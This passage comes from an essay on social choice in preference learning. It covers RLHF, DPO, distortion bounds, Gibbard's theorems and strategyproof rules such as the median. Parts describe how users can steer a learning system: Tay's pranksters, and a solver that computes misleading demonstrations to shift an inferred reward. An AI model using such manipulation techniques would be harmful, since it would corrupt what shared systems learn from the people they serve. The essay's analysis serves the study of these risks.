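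Adding more teachers doesn't always close this gap. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem with three actions, each the favourite of exactly a third of the teachers, although one action is best under the common weights. A different set of common weights makes another action best but splits the teachers' favourites in the same way. So even with infinitely many teachers, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than copying a teacher chosen at random.

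They also have an encouraging result for problems with a single state, Gaussian noise and enough features. Their algorithm looks for common weights that would lead people to choose each action as often as they do. In simulations with 500 teachers and three actions, it found the best action almost every time over a wide range of settings, including some where few teachers chose that action and the most popular one was wrong.

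That algorithm works because the noise distribution is known. Alice's and Bob's values could also be modelled as noisy copies of their average, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), but real tastes often fall into clusters, and nobody knows their distribution in advance. The goal also depends on why people differ. Copying either Alice or Bob is a sensible approximation if they differ because one made a mistake, but if they want different things, copying one at random yields an average of 0.3 per round when 0.4 was available.

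### One reward model for everyone

RLHF typically pools comparisons from many people without recording who made them. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons by giving each answer a score, r. In this model, someone prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. The model makes sense for one person who sometimes errs, but for people whose preferences differ, there may be no set of scores that fits their choices.

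Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others, picks B. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled reward model always ranks answers by their Borda count if it has unlimited data in which all pairs are compared equally often. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. In the example, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, but 60% actually prefer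 A.

B may be the better answer even if most people prefer A. If 60% of people value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5, the averages are 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. But if the first group's values are 1, 0.1 and 0 and the second's are 0, 0.2 and 0.1, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.14. Each group ranks the answers in the same order in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

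Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so RLHF trains it to mention them less. Suppose hearing about the grants lowers utility by 1 for each of the 80% of users with high incomes and raises it by 20 for each of the others. Mentioning the grants then raises average utility by 3.2, but loses 80% of comparisons. The Borda count in effect replaces each utility with its rank among that person's own utilities, which reduces the influence of strong preferences. They point out that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

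The ranking does match average utility when people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition is close to the assumption about like-minded teachers. It fails for Pell Grants because people disagree about them far more than about most other advice.

Borda counts also depend on which answers people happen to compare. In the example with A, B and C, if the data contain A and B equally often, B scores higher than A only if C, which is nobody's favourite, makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of the paper's examples, increasing the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses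 the ranking of the other two.

Another of their examples has three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 4/3 and medium ones have an average of 1, but DPO ranks medium ones first. Alice and Bob's robot made the opposite mistake, missing a good compromise because it saw only their favourites. A Borda count can favour a poor compromise because few people rank it last.

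Comparisons are even less suited to some other objectives. Different sets of rewards can fit the same comparisons, and not every way of combining people's rewards ranks the answers the same under all of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum, plus a constant, does. The minimum and the Nash product don't, because comparisons don't reveal where each person's zero is.

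The analogy with voting has limits. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, by Dai and Fleisig, notes that voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes while the data are being collected. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point but still treats every such training objective as a collective decision rule.

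A robot can at least detect that its data mix different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on comparisons of which half were judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But the conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions. When people have different tastes, a wide distribution shows that they disagree but doesn't show whose preference should count.

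### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use distortion to measure the damage. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility. Fickinger and colleagues apply the same ratio to their own mechanism.

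They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). People's utilities can differ in any way within that range, but β is the same for everyone. They also assume unlimited data. People's mistakes help because they show how much people care, as with Alice and Bob. If people always chose what they prefer, the Borda count would have infinite distortion.

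They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which is named after the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash product. It is based on a game in which two players each propose an answer and a random person chooses one. Nash learning selects an equilibrium strategy, which may choose at random among several answers. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, it selects that answer, so it would pick A in the example above.

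RLHF also normally limits how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. The table gives distortion for large β, with and without this limit.

| Method | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

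The exact bound for Nash learning is (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Without a limit, the guarantee for RLHF is the square of that bound, about 5.5.

The proof replaces the S-shaped curve with straight lines, because averages over people carry through straight lines but not through curves. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

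σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)u − (σ(β) − 1/2)v.

With β = 4.6, the right-hand side is 1.15u − 0.49v. An equilibrium strategy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, including the best one. Averaging the inequality over people gives 0 ≤ 1.15 × (average utility of Nash learning) − 0.49 × (best average utility), so the best average utility is at most 1.15/0.49 = 2.34 times that of Nash learning.

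In RLHF without a limit, the answer with the highest Borda count does at least as well against the other answers in the data as the best answer does, but it may still lose to the best answer head to head. Gölz and colleagues therefore use the inequality twice, once to compare the winner with the average answer in the data and again to compare that average answer with the best one, which squares the factor.

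To prove that no method can do better than Nash learning with one comparison per person, they construct a population in which both answers in any comparison are equally likely to win. When β = 4.6, as before, about 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so each answer wins half of its comparisons. The special answer has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from the data.

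RLHF can do much worse when there is a limit on how far training can move the model from the original. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve an answer c that the original model almost never gives. Training can't make c common, so in practice the choice is between a and b. With β = 4.6, let 4% of people value b at 1 and the other two answers at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. Then b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time. RLHF therefore gives b the higher score, although a would win 70% of direct comparisons with b and is worth about five times as much on average. That ratio grows exponentially with β. If the two answers in each comparison are not sampled independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any β.

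These are worst cases, and the exponential one depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers match. Their results are good evidence that RLHF has no general guarantee of high average utility, but they don't show how much utility deployed models lose.

### Guarantees for groups

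A method can have low distortion for the whole population and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy whose answers can depend on which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, it meets the same bound as Nash learning, 2.34 in the example, for every group. They compare each group's average utility with what the group would get from the best fixed policy for it.

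If the groups didn't overlap, each could have its own Nash learning problem. But a retired engineer with children may belong to three groups and can get only one answer. Treating each combination of groups separately divides the data too finely, since ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one candidate policy per group and give each user a weighted mixture of the policies for her groups. After each comparison, they update the policies and weights for all of that user's groups. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

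The guarantee improves if a group's members agree. If they share a favourite answer and the limit on training allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the old bound cannot be improved.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Each person contributed one simulated comparison to the training data. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the group method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when coffee was served at random. Nash learning, which learns one policy for everybody, therefore served that group worse than random choice did. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to a question under different personas. The corresponding figures were 1.07 for the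 group method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers.

The coffee result uses real tastes, but the researchers derived the comparisons from ratings, which they treated as utilities. They also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data. The test therefore shows that useful groups can exist, but a company would still have to find them for its own users.

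### What more information would buy

The most direct remedy is to ask people how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's utilities by least squares recovers the average utility of each answer, which comparisons can't do in general. But people report ratings, not utilities, and one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, so the problem of choosing units remains. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites work that also uses response times. These could help if people decide faster when they care more, but careless people may also answer quickly.

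When a question splits people evenly, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two firm camps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity, which arises because a forced choice hides ties. The robot could tell these cases apart by asking everyone twice, since indifferent people would change their answer about half the time and people in firm camps wouldn't change it. If indifferent people repeat their first answer, the robot would have to ask related questions or let people say they have no preference.

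Repeated answers would also help with the population that Gölz and colleagues constructed. Suppose each person compares the special answer with four others and makes independent errors. The special answer wins all four comparisons for about 7.8% of people, compared with 6.25% if every comparison were a coin toss. With enough people, a robot could detect this difference. But it would need a new method to use the difference, because Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound applies to a wide class of voting rules, including the Borda count and Nash learning, however many comparisons each person makes.

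Shirali and colleagues can correct part of DPO's error with only two answers per person. Correcting all of it is harder. If every type of user labels every pair, one training objective finds the best policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no objective of this kind can use the other pairs. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and colleagues, that finding the mix of types requires people to rank at least three answers at a time.

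Group labels are most useful when people can receive different answers. Suppose half of users value one answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest have the opposite preference. Any policy that ignores the labels gives users 0.5 on average, but one that uses them to give each user their preferred answer gives everyone 1. Labels can't give everyone their preferred option when the decision is shared, such as the colour of a wall. The robot then needs to learn how much each group cares, as well as which colour it prefers.

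## Why people may mislead the robot

The people in the previous section's models behave honestly. But when a robot combines several people's preferences, one person can often get a result she likes better by misrepresenting her own preferences.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share a lamp with a brightness setting between 0 and 1. Alice wants it at 0.2, Bob at 0.3 and Carol at 0.7, and each is happier the closer the setting is to their preferred number. The robot asks all three what they want and sets the lamp to the mean of their answers. If everyone is honest, the mean is 0.4. If Carol reports 1 instead of 0.7, the mean rises to 0.5, which is closer to what she wants.

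To get exactly 0.7, Carol would need the three reports to add up to 2.1. Alice and Bob contribute 0.5, so she would have to report 1.6, and 1 is the closest she can get. She doesn't need to know their reports precisely, because 1 is her best report whenever theirs add up to 1.1 or less.

Alice and Bob can exaggerate too. If Carol reports 1, they do best to report 0, and the mean falls to 0.33. These reports form a Nash equilibrium, although Carol is worse off than if everyone had been honest. The robot also learns very little, since three people who wanted 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would have the same reason to report 0, 0 and 1.

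Influencing the robot's beliefs helped both players in the office-supplies game, whereas Carol's exaggeration helps her at the expense of Alice and Bob.

### Gibbard's theorems

A better rule than the mean might remove the problem, but every rule has limits. Allan Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that if a rule can produce three or more outcomes and leaves nothing to chance, either one person can dictate the outcome or people will sometimes gain by voting strategically.

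The precise theorem is about game forms, which give each person a set of strategies and assign an outcome to every combination of strategies, without specifying how much anyone values the outcomes. A strategy is dominant for someone if, whatever the others do, no other strategy gives her a better outcome. A game form is straightforward if everyone has a dominant strategy for every way of ranking the outcomes. A dictator is a person who has, for each possible outcome, a strategy that guarantees it. The theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

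This definition doesn't mention honesty. *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) points out that a game form doesn't specify which strategy honestly represents a given ranking, so calling a strategy dishonest requires an extra definition. Such a definition is easy to supply for ballots but harder for demonstrations. The mixed batch of paperclips and staples wasn't what the human would have made alone, yet it gave the robot a better idea of what she wanted. Gibbard's condition doesn't require a definition of honesty, since it depends only on whether each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

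The proof constructs a group ranking from a straightforward game form. It compares outcomes x and y by moving both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order between them, and checking which one results when everyone plays a dominant strategy. Gibbard showed that these comparisons form a ranking that meets all the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem except the ban on dictators. By Arrow's theorem, a group ranking of three or more options must follow one person's ranking if it respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two. That person is also a dictator in the original game form.

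Rules that use chance do only slightly better. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) proved that, with finite numbers of people, strategies and outcomes, any straightforward rule must be a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Under a unilateral rule only one person can influence the outcome, and under a duple rule only two fixed outcomes are possible. For example, a robot could pick a user at random and do what she wants, or pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

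Both procedures are strategyproof, but they can yield less welfare than the best arm would. In the earlier game with three arms, Alice's values were 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob's were 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Following a random user yields an average of 0.3 per person. Voting on a random pair of arms, with ties settled by a coin toss, yields 0.33, and the best arm yields 0.4. Conitzer and Walsh note in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that with three or more options, choosing a dictator at random is the only strategyproof rule that guarantees a Pareto-optimal outcome.

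### Demonstrations as votes

Fickinger and colleagues show that the 1978 theorem also applies to robots that learn from behaviour. In their model, each of N people gives the robot one demonstration, which is a sequence of T states and actions. The robot processes the demonstrations with some algorithm and then carries out a sequence of its own, possibly with some randomness. Only finitely many sequences exist, so the whole procedure is a game form in which the demonstrations are the votes and the robot's behaviour is the outcome. If the procedure is straightforward, it must be a mixture of unilateral and duple procedures. (The theorem considers only demonstrations that are dominant for a whole range of similar rewards, which excludes a demonstration that is dominant for just one exact set of values.)

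The theorem holds for any inference algorithm the robot uses and any social welfare function it maximises. The same reasoning applies to RLHF, because a rater's answers to a finite list of comparisons are also a strategy.

An example from Conitzer and Walsh applies directly to a one-step task. Three people each demonstrate action A, B or C, and the robot adopts the most common one, breaking ties alphabetically. Carol likes C best and A least, and she expects Alice to demonstrate A and Bob to demonstrate B. If she demonstrates C, the three actions tie and the robot chooses A. If she demonstrates B, the robot chooses B, which she prefers to A. But if Alice were going to demonstrate C, Carol should demonstrate C too, so she has no dominant strategy.

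Gibbard's theorems assume that people may have any preferences. In the lamp example, people always prefer settings closer to their favourite, so taking the median report instead of the mean would remove the incentive to exaggerate. Payments can also make honesty worthwhile if a given sum is worth the same to people whatever the outcome. Fickinger and colleagues set both solutions aside because the rewards in real tasks can have many peaks, and their robot and its users don't exchange money.

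The theorems also assume that people care only about the final outcome. If someone demonstrates a task by doing her own work, misleading the robot may mean doing that work badly. The first version of Fickinger and colleagues' paper therefore applies the 1973 theorem only when people care little enough about the demonstration itself compared with what the robot does afterwards.

Where the theorems apply, they imply that someone can gain by being strategic in some situations, not that people always can. Vlek lists ignorance and integrity among the reasons someone might not manipulate a vote, although the lamp example shows that a rough idea of the other reports can be enough to manipulate successfully.

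### Computing a misleading demonstration

Fickinger and colleagues show that the difficulty of working out a misleading demonstration doesn't protect feature matching, a widely used approach to learning from demonstrations. Finding a route across a grid that will mislead a learning algorithm sounds much harder than exaggerating a number. Researchers in social choice have studied since 1989 whether this kind of difficulty could protect a voting rule.

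In the version they study, the robot assumes that a sequence τ is worth φ(τ)·ω. Here φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the sequence contains, such as the number of steps spent on each type of ground, and ω gives each feature a weight. The robot assumes that people choose τ with probability proportional to e^(φ(τ)·ω), and it looks for the single ω that makes all N demonstrations most likely. At that ω, the feature counts the model expects equal the average counts in the demonstrations:

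E[φ(τ)] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N.

The robot's estimate therefore depends on the demonstrations only through their average, as the lamp setting did.

To exploit this, a strategic human first works out φ*, the feature counts that her own weights would produce. If all the demonstrations averaged φ*, the robot would infer her weights and apply them to the whole group. To bring the average to φ*, her demonstration needs feature counts equal to N times φ* minus the sum of everyone else's counts. For Carol, this was 3 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 1.6.

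As in Carol's case, the target may be out of reach. She then looks for the behaviour whose counts are closest to it, measured by the sum of squared differences. Searching every possible sequence would take far too long, but she can describe her behaviour by the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. The feature counts are linear in these probabilities, and so are all the constraints. The probabilities must match the starting position, and the chance of being in a state must equal the chance of arriving there from the step before. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints takes only polynomial time. On a grid of 30 cells with five possible moves and 40 steps, the problem has 6,000 unknowns, although there are about 10²⁸ sequences of moves.

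Fickinger and colleagues tested the method with two simulated humans on a 5 × 6 grid with three features and 40 steps. Each human gave one demonstration. The robot pooled the two demonstrations, inferred a reward from them and followed the best route under it. The strategic human's weights were (0.9, 1, 0), so she valued the first two features almost equally and didn't care about the third. The solver also gave some weight to the reward she earned while demonstrating.

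When the other human's weights were (1, 0, 0), she did best to demonstrate her own favourite route. When they were (0, 0, 1), the solver found a different route for her, which changed both the reward the robot inferred and the path it took. Her best demonstration therefore depended on the other human's preferences. In the later version of the paper, Fickinger and colleagues report that the solver needed very little time and that the robot's behaviour produced more social welfare when she was honest.

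The demonstration with the closest feature counts isn't necessarily the one that earns her the most. The first version describes the solver as heuristic and its answers as approximate, while the later one says it computes a best response. The one-step example with Carol doesn't depend on the solver, though, and is enough to show that such a robot isn't straightforward.

The manipulation also depends on what the robot does with the reward it infers. Suppose the robot only reproduced the average feature counts of the N demonstrations, and each person's true reward was a weighted sum of the same features. Each person's reward from the robot would then be the average of her rewards from the demonstrations. She controls only one of these, so she would do best to demonstrate her favourite behaviour. Such a robot achieves the same expected rewards as one that copies a random teacher, which Gibbard's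 1978 theorem allows. A robot that instead maximises the inferred reward may take a completely different route after a small change in the weights, so a misleading demonstration can be worthwhile.

A designer could look for a method that is harder to manipulate, but research on voting rules is discouraging. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Conitzer and Walsh warn that such results concern only the worst case. They describe an algorithm whose running time grows as 1.62^K with the number of options K, and 1.62^K is only about 15,500 for 20 options. The algorithm often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of options.

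Users' lack of information may protect the robot from being misled better than their lack of computing power does. The solver in the grid experiment could use the other human's demonstration, while a real user may have to guess what everyone else has shown the robot.

### What went wrong with Tay

Fickinger and colleagues use Tay, the chatbot that pranksters trained to make racist comments, to separate three problems. The first is that people could manipulate Tay's input. Unlike people whose ordinary conversations are recorded in chat logs, Tay's users knew they were talking to a learning system and could use it for their own purposes. The second is the conflict between Tay's makers and its users over what it was for, which would have existed even if every user had been honest. The third is the conflict among the users themselves over the same question.

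The pranksters gained influence by sending extremely racist messages and by sending many of them. The extreme messages resemble Carol's report of 1. Sending many messages exploits a separate weakness, which the voting model avoids by giving each person one vote. If Carol could report 1 three times, the mean of the five reports would be exactly 0.7. Counting each person once would prevent this but still let her exaggerate.

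Tay is better evidence that a few users can take over a shared system than that they misreport what they want, because some of the pranksters may have wanted Tay to talk the way they taught it to.

### Evidence from real users and raters

Experiments show that people change their behaviour when they know an AI system is learning from it, though not always for their own gain. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Across five experiments, people who believed they were training an AI proposer changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. They kept choosing this way after learning that their choices would no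 longer train anything. According to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the sums at stake were only $1 to $6.

A follow-up tested for self-interest more directly. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that their choices would train an AI to respond to proposals in a later session of their own or someone else's. Someone trying to earn as much as possible should accept unfair offers, because doing so earns money immediately and trains the AI to accept unfair offers later. Participants rejected them instead. The robot would still learn the wrong thing if it took their choices as a record of how they normally behave, but a model of selfish misreporting wouldn't predict the error.

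Evidence of strategic behaviour is clearer when people expect to live with the results. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which 750 participants used a music player. Half knew they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and the rest knew only that their behaviour would help researchers learn about musical tastes. People adapted their behaviour to how they thought the algorithm worked. Many admitted to "gaming" their own algorithm, while a sizeable group said they didn't want to manipulate it. But these listeners were steering their own recommendations, so their behaviour is closer to teaching in a game with one human than to Carol's exaggeration.

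Uber drivers provide an example with a real conflict of interest. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) cites 2017 research that found drivers coordinated the times they logged on and off the app to influence its surge pricing.

The mix of strategic and honest users matters, because rules open to manipulation favour people who know how to manipulate them. Conitzer and Walsh list this among the drawbacks of strategic voting, along with the effort people waste on it. In the lamp example, Carol gains from exaggerating only if Alice and Bob don't exaggerate too.

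There is little evidence that the paid raters who supply much of the data for RLHF misreport strategically. Recent work on the quality of their answers concerns other problems, which can arise without anyone trying to influence the model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often answer without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift many raters' answers in the same direction.

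Raters may have little reason to give misleading feedback, since most have no particular stake in how the finished model behaves. That could change if companies collected more feedback from their own users, or from groups with a commercial or political interest in a model's answers. Checks for inconsistency might not catch such people, because someone who exaggerates on purpose can do so consistently.

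## Rules that make honest teaching pay

Gibbard's theorems apply when people care only about the final outcome, may have any preferences and can't exchange money. A designer can drop one of these assumptions or settle for the randomized rules that the theorems allow. Each approach has a drawback, usually lower welfare.

### Demonstrations that are costly to fake

A chef who teaches a kitchen robot by cooking for her own customers has to serve whatever she cooks, so misleading the robot costs her a good evening's work. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if it learns from work whose results matter enough to the people doing it. In their model, person i chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

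β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(τ_R)],

where τ_R is what the robot then does and β is the weight she puts on her own work compared with the robot's. (This β is unrelated to the β that measured how rarely people make mistakes.) When β is 0, Gibbard's theorems apply.

A high enough β removes the incentive to lie. In a task with one step and whole-number rewards from 0 to G, a human who gives a demonstration that isn't one of her favourites earns at least 1 less, so she loses at least β. She can gain at most G by influencing the robot, so she has no incentive to lie if β > G. If rewards aren't whole numbers, the smallest gap γ between her best reward and a lower one replaces 1, and the condition becomes β > G/γ. Alice values the three arms at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so for her β must be above 0.6/0.2 = 3.

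Fickinger and colleagues state these bounds without proof for tasks with any number of steps T, where G is the limit on the reward for each step. For longer tasks, the bounds are too low. Suppose Carol values actions C, B and A at 2, 1 and 0 per step, the task has ten steps and β is 3. The robot treats the last action of each demonstration as a vote, breaks ties alphabetically and repeats the winner ten times. If Alice ends with A and Bob with B, demonstrating C throughout gives Carol 3 × 20 = 60 from her own work and nothing from the robot. Switching to B on the last step gives her 3 × 19 + 10 = 67. But if Alice ends with C instead, Carol does better to end with C too. So she has no dominant strategy, even though β is greater than G = 2. The bound has to account for the reward over the whole task, so it should be β > TG. The gap γ also has to be measured between whole demonstrations, since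 the totals for two demonstrations can be closer together than the rewards for any two steps.

Ties cause a problem that no value of β can fix. If Carol values B and C equally and A at nothing, she loses nothing by demonstrating either B or C. When Alice votes for A, Carol should demonstrate whichever of B or C Bob votes for. The claim that every mechanism becomes straightforward is therefore false when someone has two equally good demonstrations, which is common on a grid with several shortest routes. It is still true that nobody gains by demonstrating something other than one of her favourites.

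The condition is also very demanding, because it requires the smallest mistake in a person's own work to matter more to her than anything the robot could do for her afterwards. But a robot is most useful when it takes over a job for years after a short period of teaching, and in that case β is small.

One way to raise β is to let people demonstrate for longer. Fickinger and colleagues considered this in the July 2020 version, in which each person pulls arms for T rounds and the robot then pulls one arm once. If the robot counts the arm each person pulled most often as her vote, Alice has to pull another arm in at least half of her rounds to change her vote. She loses at least 0.2 × T/2 by doing so, while the robot's single pull is worth at most 0.6 to her, so honesty is her best choice if T is above 6. If the robot pulled its arm 100 times, T would have to be above 600.

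Smaller values of β still help. Suppose three people vote on three options, each person's values add up to 1, and the robot breaks ties at random. Carol has a reason to lie only when one of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. Voting for her favourite then produces a three-way tie, which gives her 1/3 on average, while voting for her second choice makes it win. If her favourite is worth a and her second choice b, she gains b − 1/3 by lying and loses β(a − b). The December 2020 paper reports that lying can benefit her for 1/3 of all possible sets of values when β is 0, and for 1/9 when β is 1. For any β the share is 1/(3 + 6β), which falls to 1/63 when β is 10 but never reaches zero. The July version gives 1/9 as the share of cases that people can manipulate by announcing a vote but not by demonstrating it. By this calculation, that share is 1/3 − 1/9 =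 2/9.

In the grid experiment, the strategic human became honest when β was above 100, and social welfare rose significantly. That threshold can't be compared with the bounds above, because the solver weighed β against the squared distance between feature counts, not against the reward she would get from the robot. Rescaling the features would therefore change the threshold.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would not have learned racist language if it had read posts from people's work accounts, because people would have faced consequences for writing such posts there. Those consequences would deter pranksters, but they would also deter honest users from expressing unpopular views. Even honest demonstrations show the robot only each person's favourite arm, so it would still miss the arm that is best for Alice and Bob together.

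### Letting people take turns at the controls

Fickinger and colleagues designed an algorithm that gets each person to reveal her whole ranking of K arms, not just her favourite. It runs for up to K rounds. In round t, each person in turn chooses an arm. If she hasn't chosen it before, the robot pulls it, she receives her reward and the arm gets 1/t points. Otherwise, nothing happens. After each round, the robot stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/K), in which case it picks an arm at random as its final action. If it completes all K rounds, it picks an arm with probability proportional to the arm's points.

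The stopping probability is chosen so that the robot uses the points exactly half the time. The robot continues after each round with probability 2^(−1/K), so it gets through all K rounds with probability (2^(−1/K))^K = 1/2. The text of the July version gives 2^(−1/K) as the probability of picking a random arm, which must be a mistake, because with three arms the robot would then use the points less than 1% of the time.

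Each arm rewards a person only once, she prefers to be rewarded sooner, and the robot may stop early, so she has a reason to choose her favourites first. The final draw gives her the same incentive, because it is equivalent to picking a person at random and then picking one of her choices with probability proportional to 1 for her first, 1/2 for her second, 1/3 for her third and so on. Each draw depends on only one person's ranking, so the rule is a mixture of unilateral rules, which Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows.

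The algorithm as printed has a loophole, though. Arm 3 is worth nothing to Alice, so in round 3 she can choose arm 1 again without losing anything, and arm 3 doesn't get the 1/3 of a point it would have received. If Bob ranks all three arms honestly, this changes the probabilities in the points draw from 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which raises the draw's value to Alice from 0.33 to 0.36. The robot can remove this incentive by sharing the missing points equally among the arms she left out.

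With that change, a short argument gives the welfare guarantee. Let W be the total value of the best arm to all N people, and let H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Someone who ranks the best arm t-th values it at no more than 1/t, because t arms are worth at least that much to her and all her values add up to 1. The best arm therefore has at least W points out of a total of N·H_K, and the points draw yields an expected total value of at least W²/(N·H_K). A random arm yields N/K. Since the robot uses each method half the time, it achieves at least

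½ (N/K + W²/(N·H_K)) ≥ W/√(K·H_K).

The last step uses the fact that the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product. Distortion is therefore at most √(K·H_K). Since H_K grows like log K, this matches the O(√(K log K)) that Fickinger and colleagues report. The bound is about 5.4 for ten arms and 23 for a hundred.

In the game with Alice and Bob, the best arm is everyone's second choice and gets the fewest points. The best possible average is 0.4 per person, but the algorithm averages 0.33, slightly less than picking an arm at random would. It keeps people honest by using a lottery that often picks a poor option, and people may be unwilling to leave an important decision to it.

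### Why the median resists exaggeration

The robot doesn't need to choose at random if people's preferences are single-peaked, as in the lamp example, where each person likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. Carol could move the mean by exaggerating, but the robot can use the median instead. Honest reports of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 have a median of 0.3, which stays the same if Carol reports 1 instead of 0.7. She can change the median only by reporting less than 0.3, which moves it further from her favourite. Alice can likewise only move it up, away from her favourite of 0.2, and Bob already has his favourite.

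Rules other than the median also work. In 1980 Hervé Moulin characterised the strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and never pick an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. As *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) recounts, each of these rules takes the median of the N reports and N − 1 fixed numbers, which act as phantom voters. With phantoms at 0 and 1, the rule for the lamp is the ordinary median. With both at 0, it picks the lowest report, 0.2. With both at 0.5, it picks 0.5 unless all three people are on the same side of it, so a designer can build in a default without giving anyone a reason to lie.

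Using the median to encourage honest reports can reduce total utility, depending on how quickly people's satisfaction falls as the setting moves away from their favourite. If it falls in proportion to the distance, the median maximises the sum of utilities. If it falls with the square of the distance, the mean of the honest reports is best, with a total loss of 0.14 compared with 0.17 at the median.

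Most robots have more than one setting. Taking the median of each setting separately works if people judge the settings separately and every combination is possible, but when the settings share a fixed total, the medians can add up to more than that total. Suppose three people each want to split a robot's working day equally between two of three tasks, and each leaves out a different task. Two people want half a day for each task, so the median for every task is half a day and the total is a day and a half. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes this problem, citing work by Burkov, Iskakov and Korgin. If the robot scales the times down to fit into one day, the time for one task depends on the reports about the others, and people may again gain by exaggerating.

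### RLHF with a median

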